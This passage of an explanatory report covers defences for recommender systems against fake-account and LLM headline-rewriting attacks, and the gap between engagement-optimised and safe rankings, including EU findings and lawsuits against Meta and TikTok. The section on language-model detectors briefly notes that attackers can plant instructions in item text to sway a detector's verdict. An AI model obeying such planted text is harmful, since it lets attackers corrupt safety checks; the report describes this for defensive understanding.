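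Vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT) is meant to apply larger changes to users with a low training loss, but the formula printed in the paper does the opposite. It gives a user with half the average loss 12% of the maximum change, and one with twice the average loss 73%. The experiments presumably used a different version of the formula, so anyone adopting VAT should check the published code.

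Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, base the size on the length of the user's embedding instead. They analysed a simplified recommender with one item, whose embedding is $v$, and users who like it ($r = 1$) or dislike it ($r = -1$). With learning rate $\eta$, an adversarial training step changes a user's embedding $p$ to

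$$p_{\text{new}} = \Big(1 - \frac{\eta\alpha\epsilon}{\lVert p\rVert}\Big)\,p + \eta(1+\alpha)\,r\,v$$

The step shortens the old embedding by a fixed length, $\eta\alpha\epsilon$, and then moves it towards or away from the item. Shortening by 0.05 removes 5% of an embedding of length 1, but half of an embedding of length 0.1. If the cut is longer than the old embedding, the old embedding reverses direction. The method PamaCF therefore uses smaller changes for users with short embeddings.

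Adversarial training provably gives this recommender a lower error than ordinary training after the same number of steps, with or without fake users. Part of the advantage comes from a longer step, since the factor $1+\alpha$ would speed up learning even with $\epsilon = 0$. The proof does not cover the exposure of a promoted item.

The table combines both groups' results for matrix factorization on Gowalla. Recall@20 is measured on clean data. The other columns show average target exposure in the top 50 under attacks with 1% fake users. DP, like Rev, optimises the fake profiles.

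| Defence | Recall@20 | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.148% | 0.120% | 0.201% | 0.246% |
| StDenoise | 0.105 | 0.200% | 0.165% | 0.292% | 0.355% |
| GraphRfi | 0.104 | 0.159% | 0.154% | 0.174% | 0.206% |
| APR | 0.131 | 0.201% | 0.184% | 0.034% | 0.261% |
| SharpCF | 0.132 | 0.204% | 0.169% | 0.303% | 0.350% |
| VAT | 0.134 | 0.121% | 0.101% | 0.028% | 0.103% |
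| PamaCF | 0.135 | 0.070% | 0.064% | 0.021% | 0.079% |

VAT and PamaCF are the only defences that lower exposure in every column, but the numbers of users involved are small. Under the Rev attack, about 300 fake accounts got each target into the lists of about 73 of the 29,858 users, and PamaCF reduced this to 24. Many of the differences under the random and bandwagon attacks are also no larger than the variation between runs.

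Zhang, Sun and colleagues also adapted the DP attack to the defences. Exposure was then 0.033% with VAT and 0.049% with the best competing defence. This test is more convincing than one against a fixed attack, but it covers only one attack on one dataset.

### Whether robustness costs accuracy

In the table, adversarial training raises accuracy on clean data by 15% or more, whereas in image recognition it usually lowers clean accuracy. The gain may occur because adversarial training shortens embeddings, which keeps the model from fitting individual histories too closely, much as dropout and other penalties do.

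If so, the gain should be smaller over a model that already has a good penalty. The baseline here was not strong. In tests by Guo and colleagues on what appears to be the same Gowalla dataset, EASE reached a Recall@20 of 0.177, well above every defended model in the table. The data splits may differ, but a service should still compare adversarial training with a better-regularised model before concluding that adversarial training improves accuracy.

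Strong changes reduce accuracy. Zhang, Cao and colleagues plotted NDCG@20 for five users, and it rose with the size of the change up to a limit that differed between users, then fell sharply. With VAT on Gowalla, accuracy was best at maximum sizes between 0.5 and 0.8 and protection stopped improving at about 0.6, so one setting was good for both. Yuan and colleagues' autoencoder had no setting on MovieLens-1M that was good for both accuracy and protection.

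Average accuracy can also hide a shift towards popular items. Anelli and colleagues explain how APR causes this shift. In their Amazon data, the most popular 20% of items received 57% of the interactions, so they were the chosen item in most BPR comparisons. BPR draws the unchosen item evenly from the catalogue, so popular items filled that role in only about 20% of comparisons. Training therefore pushes popular items up more often than down. With BPR, these pushes soon fade, and after a few rounds more than 85% of comparisons barely changed the model. APR makes the comparisons difficult again, so the pushes continue. Coverage and novelty fell with APR on both of their small datasets.

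The attacks in the table promoted items that appeared in nobody's top 50 beforehand, so a defence that pushed all obscure items down would do well in such a test while harming honest sellers. VAT also did better than the other defences when the attack promoted popular items, which suggests that it does more than push obscure items down. Testers should still measure the exposure of obscure items that nobody is promoting.

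### Checks at ranking time

After training a new model, a service can compare each item's exposure with its exposure under the previous model. In the earlier example of 100,000 users, the promoted item went from 100 lists to 8,000, an increase this check would easily catch. But a genuine hit can rise just as fast. To distinguish the two, the service could train a second model without accounts created in the past month. If the item drops back to about 100 lists, its rise depends on new accounts and is worth investigating. This method requires an extra training run and misses attackers who use old or hijacked accounts.

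Changes to item descriptions need a different check. A service can score the old and new versions for a sample of users and hold back edits that sharply raise an item's rank. A person then has to decide whether the new description is misleading or simply better.

### Keeping scores stable when headlines change

Another option is to train the recommender to react less to wording. Chen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, did this for news, where a publisher can use a language model to rewrite a headline for a higher rank without changing the facts. Their method has three steps:

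1. Collect rewritten headlines for the training articles from 16 combinations of language model and rewriting method, and discard those that change the facts.
2. Each time an article comes up in training, draw one of its rewrites at random.
3. Score the original and the rewrite for the same reader, and penalise the difference.

With $f(h_u, x)$ as the score of headline $x$ for a reader with history $h_u$, the penalty is

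$$d = \left(\frac{f(h_u, \tilde x) - f(h_u, x)}{\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\tilde x$ is the rewrite and $\tau$ a fixed scale. Training minimises the ordinary loss on clicks plus 0.3 times the average penalty, with clicked and unclicked articles counting equally. Because the defence works only through training, it doesn't slow down recommendations.

Chen and colleagues tested three news recommenders on MIND by rewriting the headlines of 300 target articles in a catalogue of 42,416. The table shows results for LANCE, an attack in which a language model uses feedback from the recommender to learn which rewrites rank higher. The two middle columns show results without a defence and with the PACT defence, and the last column shows how PACT changes accuracy.

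| Recommender | Cases where the rewrite raised the rank | Average places gained | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAML | 57.1% → 52.6% | 1,444 → 205 | −0.3% |
| NRMS | 61.4% → 55.4% | 2,275 → 1,271 | −0.8% |
| LSTUR | 56.6% → 53.3% | 959 → 50 | +0.5% |

A meaningless rewrite would raise an article's rank in about half of all cases. PACT removed roughly half to two-thirds of the attack's advantage above that baseline, and it did better than two earlier defences that use rewritten text. It remained effective against rewriting methods left out of its training and against attackers who retrained against the defended model. With NRMS, however, rewriting still raised an article by more than 1,200 places on average.

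An article can gain places in the middle of a catalogue without being seen. Without a defence, a reader's top 50 contained an average of 0.13 to 0.32 target articles, out of 300, under LANCE, and PACT reduced this to between 0.10 and 0.24. Fifty articles picked at random would contain an average of 0.35 targets. The tests therefore show more about rank in general than about promotion to the top of the list.

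Chen and colleagues state that PACT leaves accuracy on clean data almost intact, but their accuracy results all come from data with rewritten headlines. The data come from a single news service in November 2019, and the models saw only headlines and categories, so longer texts and product descriptions remain untested. The method also assumes that wording shouldn't affect a score as long as the facts stay the same. But some readers care about style, and a publisher who replaces a confusing headline with a clear one would gain less with PACT.

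### Language models as detectors

A language model can assess whether a profile is fraudulent without prior examples of the particular attack. Wang, Cui and colleagues describe LoRec, which uses a language model to estimate how likely each user is to be fraudulent and gives suspicious users less weight in training. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested a related detector, LLM4Dec, with matrix factorization on MIND. It cut exposure under the bandwagon attack from 0.17% to 0.08% and left accuracy unchanged. VAT, which uses no text, cut exposure to 0.03%. Because LLM4Dec needs item descriptions, Zhang, Sun and colleagues could not test it on Gowalla or Yelp.

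Other detectors examine the items. RewriteDetection splits a description in two and uses a language model to judge whether someone has maliciously rewritten part of it. P-Scanner fine-tunes a language model on many examples of altered titles. But honest sellers also use language models to write descriptions, so a detector that mainly recognises machine-written text would flag theirs too.

Unlike statistics such as DegSim, these detectors read text that the attacker wrote, which makes them vulnerable in a new way. An attacker can test different wordings on a similar model and keep one that it accepts, or include instructions meant to influence the detector's verdict. Language models also create new weaknesses in the recommender itself. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which search models ranked machine-written text higher and simulated recommenders amplified that bias over time. A seller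 could therefore rank higher by having a language model rewrite a description, even without tuning it to the recommender.

### Choosing a defence

The choice of defence depends on what the attacker can change. Account controls and simple statistics are a sensible start against someone who registers thousands of accounts with similar histories, and they don't require a new model. These statistics may miss a few hundred optimised profiles, so a service that faces them and already uses matrix factorization or LightGCN could try VAT or PamaCF. Neither method helps if a seller only rewrites a description. In that case, the service needs consistency training or a check on edits. If an attacker controls both accounts and content, the service needs to test all the defences together.

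Every detector also flags some genuine users. Suppose a service has 100,000 genuine users and 1,000 fake accounts, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine users. It flags 900 fake accounts and 2,000 genuine users. With only 100 fake accounts, it would flag 90 of them and still flag 2,000 genuine users. GraphRfi lowered accuracy on Gowalla even without an attack, which Zhang, Cao and colleagues attribute to wrongly flagging genuine users.

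Deleting flagged accounts does the most harm to wrongly flagged people, who lose their recommendations. A milder approach is to leave flagged histories out when learning the item embeddings, then use those embeddings to recommend items to everyone, including flagged users. Flagged fake accounts then can't affect other people's recommendations, and a wrongly flagged person still gets a personal list. That list may be worse if the flagged users include most of the people who share that person's tastes, because the model loses much of its evidence about the items they like. A service should therefore check which items lose the most records and give flagged users a way to appeal.

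## Where an accurate ranking and a safe one differ

Suppose a recommender ranks held-out items well, its training data contains no mistaken clicks, and nobody has attacked it. It can still harm the people who use it. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. Accuracy tests reward a model for predicting recorded behaviour.
2. Recorded behaviour reflects impulse and whatever the service happened to show, as well as what people would choose on reflection.
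3. Some items harm people who watch them, or who watch a great many of them.
4. A model can therefore predict behaviour very well and still recommend harmful items.

The claim about accuracy follows from how Recall and NDCG work, and it also applies to the signals that services themselves use. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, note that platforms rank content by signals such as likes, comments and playing time. Many platforms also survey users about their satisfaction, but this produces orders of magnitude less data. Services therefore use engagement as a proxy for what people value. The disagreement is about how good this proxy is and how much harm follows when it fails.

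### Three videos for one viewer

Suppose a viewer called Freya often watches extreme weight-loss videos, and the service has three candidates for her next video. "Harm" means the video worsens her mood or her eating. The numbers are invented. A real service could estimate the watch probabilities only roughly and the harm probabilities hardly at all.

| Candidate | Probability that she watches | Probability of harm if she does | Watched, per 100 showings | Harmful, per 100 showings |
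|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme fasting diary | 0.6 | 0.3 | 60 | 18 |
| Cooking video | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Climbing video | 0.4 | 0.01 | 40 | 0.4 |

An accurate ranking follows the first column of numbers, so it puts the fasting diary first. Per 100 showings, the diary gets 10 more viewings than the cooking video and 17.5 more harmful viewings. Moving the diary to third place would be safer, but it would lower the expected DCG@3, a measure of accuracy, from 1.12 to 1.05.

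A more accurate model wouldn't help, because these are already the true probabilities, but a less accurate one might. If the model wrongly estimated her chance of watching the diary at 0.45, it would recommend the cooking video first.

Robustness methods don't help either. Freya meant to watch the fasting diaries, so there is no misclick to remove. The diaries also fit her history. At a predicted probability of 0.6, a recorded viewing has a loss of only 0.51, so the truncated loss would normally keep it, and the reweighted loss would leave it with 90% of its full weight. A fraud detector shouldn't flag Freya because she is a real user, and nobody has disguised the video.

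A robust recommender would put the diary first more reliably. It might also adjust more slowly if she tried to stop. If its rankings barely change when somebody adds a few false records, they may also barely change when she adds a few true ones, for instance by skipping the next five diaries.

Asking Freya for her opinion would help only if she disliked what she watched. Somebody with an eating disorder can be quite satisfied with a video that makes the disorder worse, and people can regret an evening of harmless comedy clips. Most of the theory is about regret rather than harm.

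### Impulse and considered choice

Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host. A guest who has emptied a bowl of crisps may want more, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl. The host can't tell which from the empty bowl. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

Their model divides each user into an impulsive self and a considered one, and judges visits by the considered self's values. A visit works as follows:

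- While the considered self is still interested, each item is worth $\bar v$ on average. The time could otherwise go to something worth $W$ per item.
- After each item, the considered self wants to continue with probability $q$. Otherwise it has had enough and gains nothing from further items.
- Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability $p$. When it does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

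Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the moreishness of the content. The considered self wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and impulse then adds $p/(1-p)$ more. If $T$ is the number of items in a visit and $S$ is the visit's net value, their averages are

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the value would be negative, the user doesn't visit, and both become 0. The table shows what happens with $\bar v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$ as the videos become more moreish.

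| Moreishness $p$ | Videos per visit | Net value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

Without impulse, longer visits can be more valuable. Starting from the top row, raising $q$ to 0.9 doubles the visit to 10 videos and its value to 20, while raising $p$ to 0.83 gives the same length but halves the value to 5. A service that tested the two changes on random groups of users would see the same increase in session length from both.

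Impulse is only one reason engagement and value can differ. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content differs from the most valuable, it is either more moreish or keeps people interested for longer while giving them less value per item. For example, a long series of instructional videos might replace one short video that would have been enough. With $p = 0$, lowering $\bar v$ from 3 to 1.5 and raising $q$ from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the length of the visit and halves its value.

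Moreish content is not always bad, either. Suppose the more tempting videos are also somewhat better, so that $\bar v$ rises steadily from 3 to 4 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. The value of a visit then rises from 10 to a peak of 11.5 at $p = 0.55$ and falls after that. Engagement keeps rising until $p$ is about 0.94, where the visit is worth nothing.

This theory describes how engagement could mislead a well-meaning service, but it doesn't measure how often that happens. It also assumes that the considered self's preferences are the real ones. That seems right for someone who tries every night to stop scrolling and can't, but less obviously right for someone who enjoys silly videos and feels a little ashamed the next morning.

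### Whether dissatisfied users leave

A common reply is that people would leave a service that gave them nothing, so in the long run engagement has to reflect the value they get.

In the model, users leave only when a visit is worth less to them than staying away. As $p$ rises from 0 to 0.9, the visit loses nine-tenths of its value while its length almost triples. The service records steadily longer visits until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net value of exactly 0. The risk of users leaving stops the service from pushing that value below zero, but doesn't stop it from pushing the value down to zero.

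Even this protection depends on the model's assumption that people judge their visits correctly. Freya may not connect her worsening mood with the fasting diaries, or may value them because of her condition. She could then keep visiting a service that harms her.

The reply works better for some kinds of content than for others. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement sacrifices little user value if nothing in the catalogue is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Suppose $p$ is never above 0.1, $\bar v$ always stays within 0.1 of 3, and the best possible visit has 5 videos and a value of about 10. The most engaging selection then gives the user at most about 1.3 less value than the best one. A library of short tutorials might come close to meeting these conditions, but an endless feed chosen from millions of clips probably doesn't.

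A service can investigate which case it is in by checking whether the number of visitors falls while sessions grow longer, and whether people report more satisfaction after longer sessions. In the example with $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0.9$, the average value of a session is 3.3 for 5 videos, 3.7 for 10, 0.7 for 20 and −14 for 40. This pattern in a survey would suggest good content combined with a strong pull to continue.

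According to Kleinberg and colleagues, studies from 2016 and 2022 found that people who gave up social media for an experiment did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that hours of use measure value. But giving up a service removes the notifications, the comparisons with friends and everything else along with the ranking, so these experiments can't show which of them mattered.

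### Feedback loops

Kleinberg and colleagues assume the content doesn't change in response to what the user does. Real services retrain their models on people's reactions to earlier recommendations, so the rankings affect the data used for later training.

Suppose Freya watches 60% of the weight-loss videos that the service shows her and 40% of the others, and these rates never change. In the first week, weight-loss videos make up half of her feed. Each week after that, the service sets their share of the feed to their share of the videos she watched the week before.

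| Week | Weight-loss share of her feed | Weight-loss share of what she watches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% |
| 3 | 69% | 77% |
| 4 | 77% | 84% |
| 5 | 84% | 88% |
| 6 | 88% | 92% |

The ratio of weight-loss videos to others grows by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, every week. By the sixth week, her history makes her look obsessed with weight loss, although her tastes haven't changed. A model that recommended almost nothing but weight-loss videos would score well on an accuracy test using that week's data.

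This rule is mistaken because it counts Freya's viewings without accounting for how often she was shown each kind of video. Dividing viewings by showings gives 60% and 40% every week, and a feed in those proportions would stay at 60% weight loss. The propensity weights that Onishi and colleagues used for obscure items rest on the same idea. But even with carefully corrected data, a recommender that always puts the video she is most likely to watch first would fill the top of her feed with weight-loss videos from the first week.

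Another kind of loop changes the person. If months of such videos raised her watch rate from 60% to 70%, the record would be accurate, so there would be nothing to correct. Small risks can also add up over many videos. A check of individual videos would pass 100 videos that each had a 1% chance of causing harm, but if the risks are independent, together they have a 63% chance of causing harm at least once.

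These calculations show what a loop could do under simple rules. Real people get bored, search for other things and hear about videos from friends, all of which can weaken or break a loop.

### Experiments on ranking

The best-known audit of engagement ranking is *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2023). It compared the first ten tweets in each participant's ranked Twitter timeline with the first ten in a chronological one, and participants answered questions about both sets. The ranked tweets contained more anger and more hostility towards the other political side. Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they did not prefer the political tweets selected by the ranking. Engagement therefore seems to have predicted what people wanted tolerably well in general but poorly for politics.

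The audit also counted how often each account appeared in the two timelines.

| Account | Appearances in the ranked timelines minus the chronological ones |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk | +1,236 |
| Ron Filipkowski | +144 |
| fasc1nate | +119 |
| CNN | −246 |
| The New York Times | −394 |
| Reuters | −518 |

Musk, who owned the platform, gained more than eight times as much as the next account. Most of the 25 accounts that lost the most belong to news organisations. That isn't necessarily a fault in the ranking, because news organisations post all day and fill much of a chronological timeline, and a reader may be glad to see less of them. The chronological timeline is a useful comparison, but it is also biased, towards accounts that post most often.

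Milli and colleagues measured what people saw and how they reacted to it, but did not follow them to see whether the ranking left them worse off. Andrew Guess and colleagues did look for lasting effects. During the 2020 US election campaign, they switched randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users, who had agreed to take part, to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, which confirms that ranking raises engagement, but their political attitudes and level of polarisation did not measurably change. The chronological feeds also showed them more content from untrustworthy sources.

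Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested whether YouTube's recommendations pull people towards partisan videos. They gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real users, then had some accounts follow only the recommendations. On average, these accounts watched less partisan content than the real users did, and the difference was largest for users who watched the most partisan videos. On this evidence, users' own choices explained more of the partisan viewing than the recommender did. The loop in Freya's feed is therefore a possibility to check for on each service.

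All three studies are about politics, and none measured body image or eating disorders. A small average effect can also include serious harm to a few people. If a ranking lowered well-being by half a standard deviation for 2% of users and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be 0.01 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A null result in a smaller study is weak evidence that a vulnerable minority is unharmed, unless the researchers recruited enough of that minority to analyze separately.

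### The European findings against Meta and TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In July 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to do either (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The finding covers infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. According to the Commission, Meta disregarded information about how much time minors spend on the apps at night, and offered time-management tools that users can easily dismiss.

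The Commission based this view on Meta's risk assessments and internal documents, a review of scientific research, and interviews with experts. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, and make the recommender "less engagement-oriented". Meta disagrees. According to Engadget's *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*, the company said the Commission had overlooked steps such as Teen Accounts, which let parents block access at night and limit daily use to 15 minutes.

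This finding provides little evidence about ranking alone, because it covers personalised recommendations as one of several features that act together. If people scroll less after Meta changes all of them, nobody will know how much of the drop came from changing the recommender. The Commission is separately investigating whether Meta's recommenders draw minors into "rabbit holes" of similar content.

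The decision's legal basis is also contestable, according to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), which suggests that the decision makes more sense as strategy and symbolism. The case was still open late in the year, when Meta agreed in a separate case to make illegal content easier to report (TechCentral.ie, *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*).

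The European Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. The February findings, described in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), covered the same kinds of features as the case against Meta. In July, the Commission accused TikTok of failing to protect the privacy of minors' accounts. The November findings were about the ranking, specifically what the algorithm shows people once it has learned their interests rather than how the app keeps them scrolling (NDTV Profit, *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes*).

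The Commission describes a mechanism close to Freya's case. StartupCafe's *Fenomenul „rabbit hole” pe TikTok*, which quotes the announcement at length in Romanian, gives the example of a user who repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss or body image. TikTok's system treats this as positive interest and recommends more of the same. The Commission also found that viewing time outweighs a user's stated wish to see less of something, that the "not interested" button may not change the feed, and that efforts to diversify recommendations don't reduce the repetition enough.

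Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* reports that the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TikTok faces fine over algorithm that steers users toward harmful videos*.

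If the Commission is right about how TikTok's system works, this is evidence that a large service puts predicted viewing above what people say they want. It is weaker evidence of harm. In its announcement, the Commission says that repeated exposure "may" increase anxiety or worsen eating disorders, which is a claim about risk. It doesn't estimate how many people the feed made ill or how they would have fared with a different ranking, though the law doesn't require such an estimate to find that a company assessed its risks badly.

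All these findings are preliminary. The companies can examine the Commission's files and reply before it decides. A final decision against either company could bring a fine of up to 6% of that company's worldwide annual turnover.

### The K.G.M. verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. She had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and said that addictive use of both had contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jury found the companies negligent in designing and operating their platforms and found that they had failed to warn users of the risks. The jury, which was not unanimous, awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the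 responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube.

The jury's instructions limit what we can learn about ranking from this verdict. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* reports that jurors had to disregard the content of the posts and videos K.G.M. saw, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, protects platforms from liability for what others post. Her lawyers focused on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. The fasting diary is a worse recommendation for Freya than the cooking video only because of its content, so a jury under these instructions could not have considered the difference.

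K.G.M.'s lawyers had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her difficulties, but not that the platforms were the only cause or the main one. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it is more like television than social media, and that she had averaged about one minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. The verdict means that most jurors found her case more convincing than these answers, but it doesn't establish a rate of harm for other users.

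In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026), and YouTube also appealed (Talk 650 KSTE, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). The verdict was still under appeal when last reported.

A second Los Angeles trial might have tested similar claims, but it ended without a verdict. The two teenage plaintiffs blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive use. TikTok and YouTube settled with both, and Meta settled with the second just after jury selection began, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Snap, the last defendant, then settled, UA.News reported in *Snap settles lawsuit over alleged harm to teenagers’ mental health*.

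Meta had already settled with most US states in August over claims that it harmed teenagers, agreeing to change Instagram and Facebook, at a reported cost of between $16.7 billion and $18 billion. A settlement of that size shows that Meta took the legal risk seriously, but no court decided whether the claims were true. Comparing users before and after the changes could provide better evidence than the lawsuits did, if the changes affect ranking and Meta lets outside researchers make the comparison.

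Other claims have failed for legal reasons. *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* (Curley, 2026) reports that in November a California appeals court declined to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok. The court agreed that school districts can't pursue such claims, which is a separate question from whether the platforms harmed their pupils. Thousands of lawsuits by individuals, schools and local governments are pending, and the companies still deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people.

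## Building safety into the ranking

If the service knew the harm probabilities in Freya's table, it could simply put the cooking video above the fasting diary. A real service has no such table and has to rank millions of videos for millions of people. To make its ranking safer, it needs to:

1. Name the harm it wants to reduce, and settle who decides what counts.
2. Find a measurement of that harm other than engagement.
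3. Choose where in the system to use the measurement.
4. Test whether people are better off, as well as whether the ranking changed.

### Naming the harm

In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2024) list 32 values that a recommender might serve, from mental health and privacy to entertainment and tradition. They merged four earlier lists and then consulted about 40 people from companies, universities and civil society groups, almost all in the United States. The list works as a checklist, but it doesn't settle conflicts between values. In one of their examples, a platform could help a user by inferring that they have a particular disease, but this would invade their privacy.

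The same conflict arises with Freya. To treat fasting diaries as harmful for her but not for other viewers, the service would have to infer that she has an eating disorder or is at risk of one. If it refuses to make such inferences, it can restrict the diaries for everyone, including many people whom the diaries would never harm.

Labellers can apply a narrow definition, such as "videos that encourage extreme fasting", much more consistently than a broad one, such as "videos that reduce well-being". Clinicians who treat eating disorders are well placed to judge which videos are dangerous. But users, the service or a regulator must decide how much viewing to give up for a given reduction in risk, because that isn't a medical question.

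### Measurements other than engagement

Better predictions of behaviour won't bring feeds closer to what users care about. Stanford University (2026) describes a study in which feeds moved further away as the algorithm became better at reading users' behaviour.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) lists alternatives to engagement signals, collected at a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

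| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score | A rater or classifier judges whether a post is clickbait | Gives every viewer the same score |
| Survey about an item | "Is this post worth your time?" | Few people answer |
| Survey about the service | "Have you experienced bullying in the past week?" | Doesn't identify which items were responsible |
| User control | A "see less like this" button | Few people use it |

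Five of the seven platforms already surveyed a random sample of users about items and trained a model to predict everyone else's answers. On one platform, these predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, explaining about 4% of the variation. That may be enough to improve millions of rankings on average, but the predictions are a poor guide to how one person will react to one video.

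Workshop participants had often found that asking whether a post makes the user angry gets significantly different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* suggests paying a panel of users for frequent answers, which would also show how their opinions change as the feed changes. For Freya, a satisfaction survey could still miss the problem because she may like the diaries. The service would need clinicians' labels, or a symptom questionnaire that volunteers fill in over several months.

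### A penalty on the score

Once the service has an estimate of harm, it can subtract it from the predicted engagement:

$$s_i = w_i - m\,h_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the probability that Freya watches video $i$, $h_i$ is the probability of harm if she does, and $m$ is the weight given to harm. The diary falls below the cooking video when $0.6 - 0.3m < 0.5 - 0.01m$, or when $m$ exceeds about 0.345. It also falls below the climbing video when $m$ exceeds about 0.69.

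| $m$ | Fasting diary | Cooking video | Climbing video | Place of the diary | NDCG@3 if the diary is the held-out item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.480 | 0.496 | 0.396 | 2 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.360 | 0.492 | 0.392 | 3 | 0.50 |

The safest ranking scores worst in the last column. A team that tuned $m$ for NDCG on validation users would tend to choose 0. The team should instead set $m$ based on a judgement about harm, and report the loss of accuracy next to the reduction in harmful exposure.

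The value of $m$ is hard to interpret in this formula because the formula subtracts the same amount whether or not Freya is likely to watch. Using $w_i(1 - m h_i)$ instead makes $m$ the number of ordinary viewings that one harmful viewing cancels out. The diary then falls to second place when $m$ is about 0.57 and to third when $m$ is about 1.14. Anyone who thinks one harmful viewing outweighs two ordinary ones would therefore put the diary last.

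Reordering doesn't help if Freya scrolls through all three videos, because she then sees the diary wherever it is ranked. A referee raised this problem in the published reviews of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady and colleagues, 2026), which describes an experiment on the social network Bluesky. If each feed reranks the same 100 posts, a user who reads all 100 sees the same content in every version.

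### Penalties, hard limits and classifier errors

A hard limit removes every video whose estimated harm is above a threshold, such as 0.2, however likely Freya is to watch it. With a penalty, a high enough watch probability can outweigh the harm. With $m = 0.7$, the diary scores 0.39 and comes third, but a diary with a watch probability of 0.75 would score 0.54 and come first. The 0.2 limit removes both diaries. The drawback of the limit is that it removes a video with an estimated harm of 0.21 but leaves the score of one at 0.19 unchanged. A service can use a limit for the worst material and a penalty for the rest.

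Both methods depend on an accurate estimate of harm. If a classifier puts the diary's harm at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the diary falls within the limit and stays first at $m = 0.7$, with a score of 0.53. The opposite error is also likely, because a video about recovering from an eating disorder uses much of the same vocabulary as a fasting diary. If the classifier rates the recovery video's harm at 0.3, Freya misses a video that might have helped her.

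Ranking also concentrates the classifier's misses at the top of the list. Suppose there are 100 fasting diaries, each with a watch probability of 0.6 and a true harm probability of 0.3. The classifier recognises 90 of them and gives each of the other ten a harm probability of 0.01. At $m = 0.7$, those ten score 0.593, well above the cooking video's 0.493, so Freya's top ten is then all fasting diaries. A hard limit would let the same ten through. The service therefore needs people to label a random sample of the videos it actually shows, since the classifier's accuracy on the whole catalogue can be high despite this failure.

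### Other places to intervene

**Filtering candidates.** Most large services first pick a set of candidates and then rank them. Removing an item from the candidates keeps it out of the feed, whatever its predicted engagement. This suits material that would harm almost anybody, but not a video that is harmless for most viewers. It also can't deal with harm that comes from watching many videos, each of which may be acceptable on its own.

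**Weighting training examples.** The service can give viewings of fasting diaries less weight when it trains the model, which weakens the loop between what Freya is shown and what the model learns. In the earlier calculation, a crime series that 300 of 1,000 similar viewers had watched got a predicted score of 0.95 with a weight of 41 per viewing. With a weight of 1, it would score 0.30. Reducing the weight affects all viewers, because they share the item's embedding, and takes effect only when the service retrains the model. It also makes the item's score hard to compare with those of programmes that keep the weight of 41. One of those programmes would score 0.56 if only 30 of the 1,000 viewers had watched it, and would rank above the item with the reduced weight that 300 had watched.

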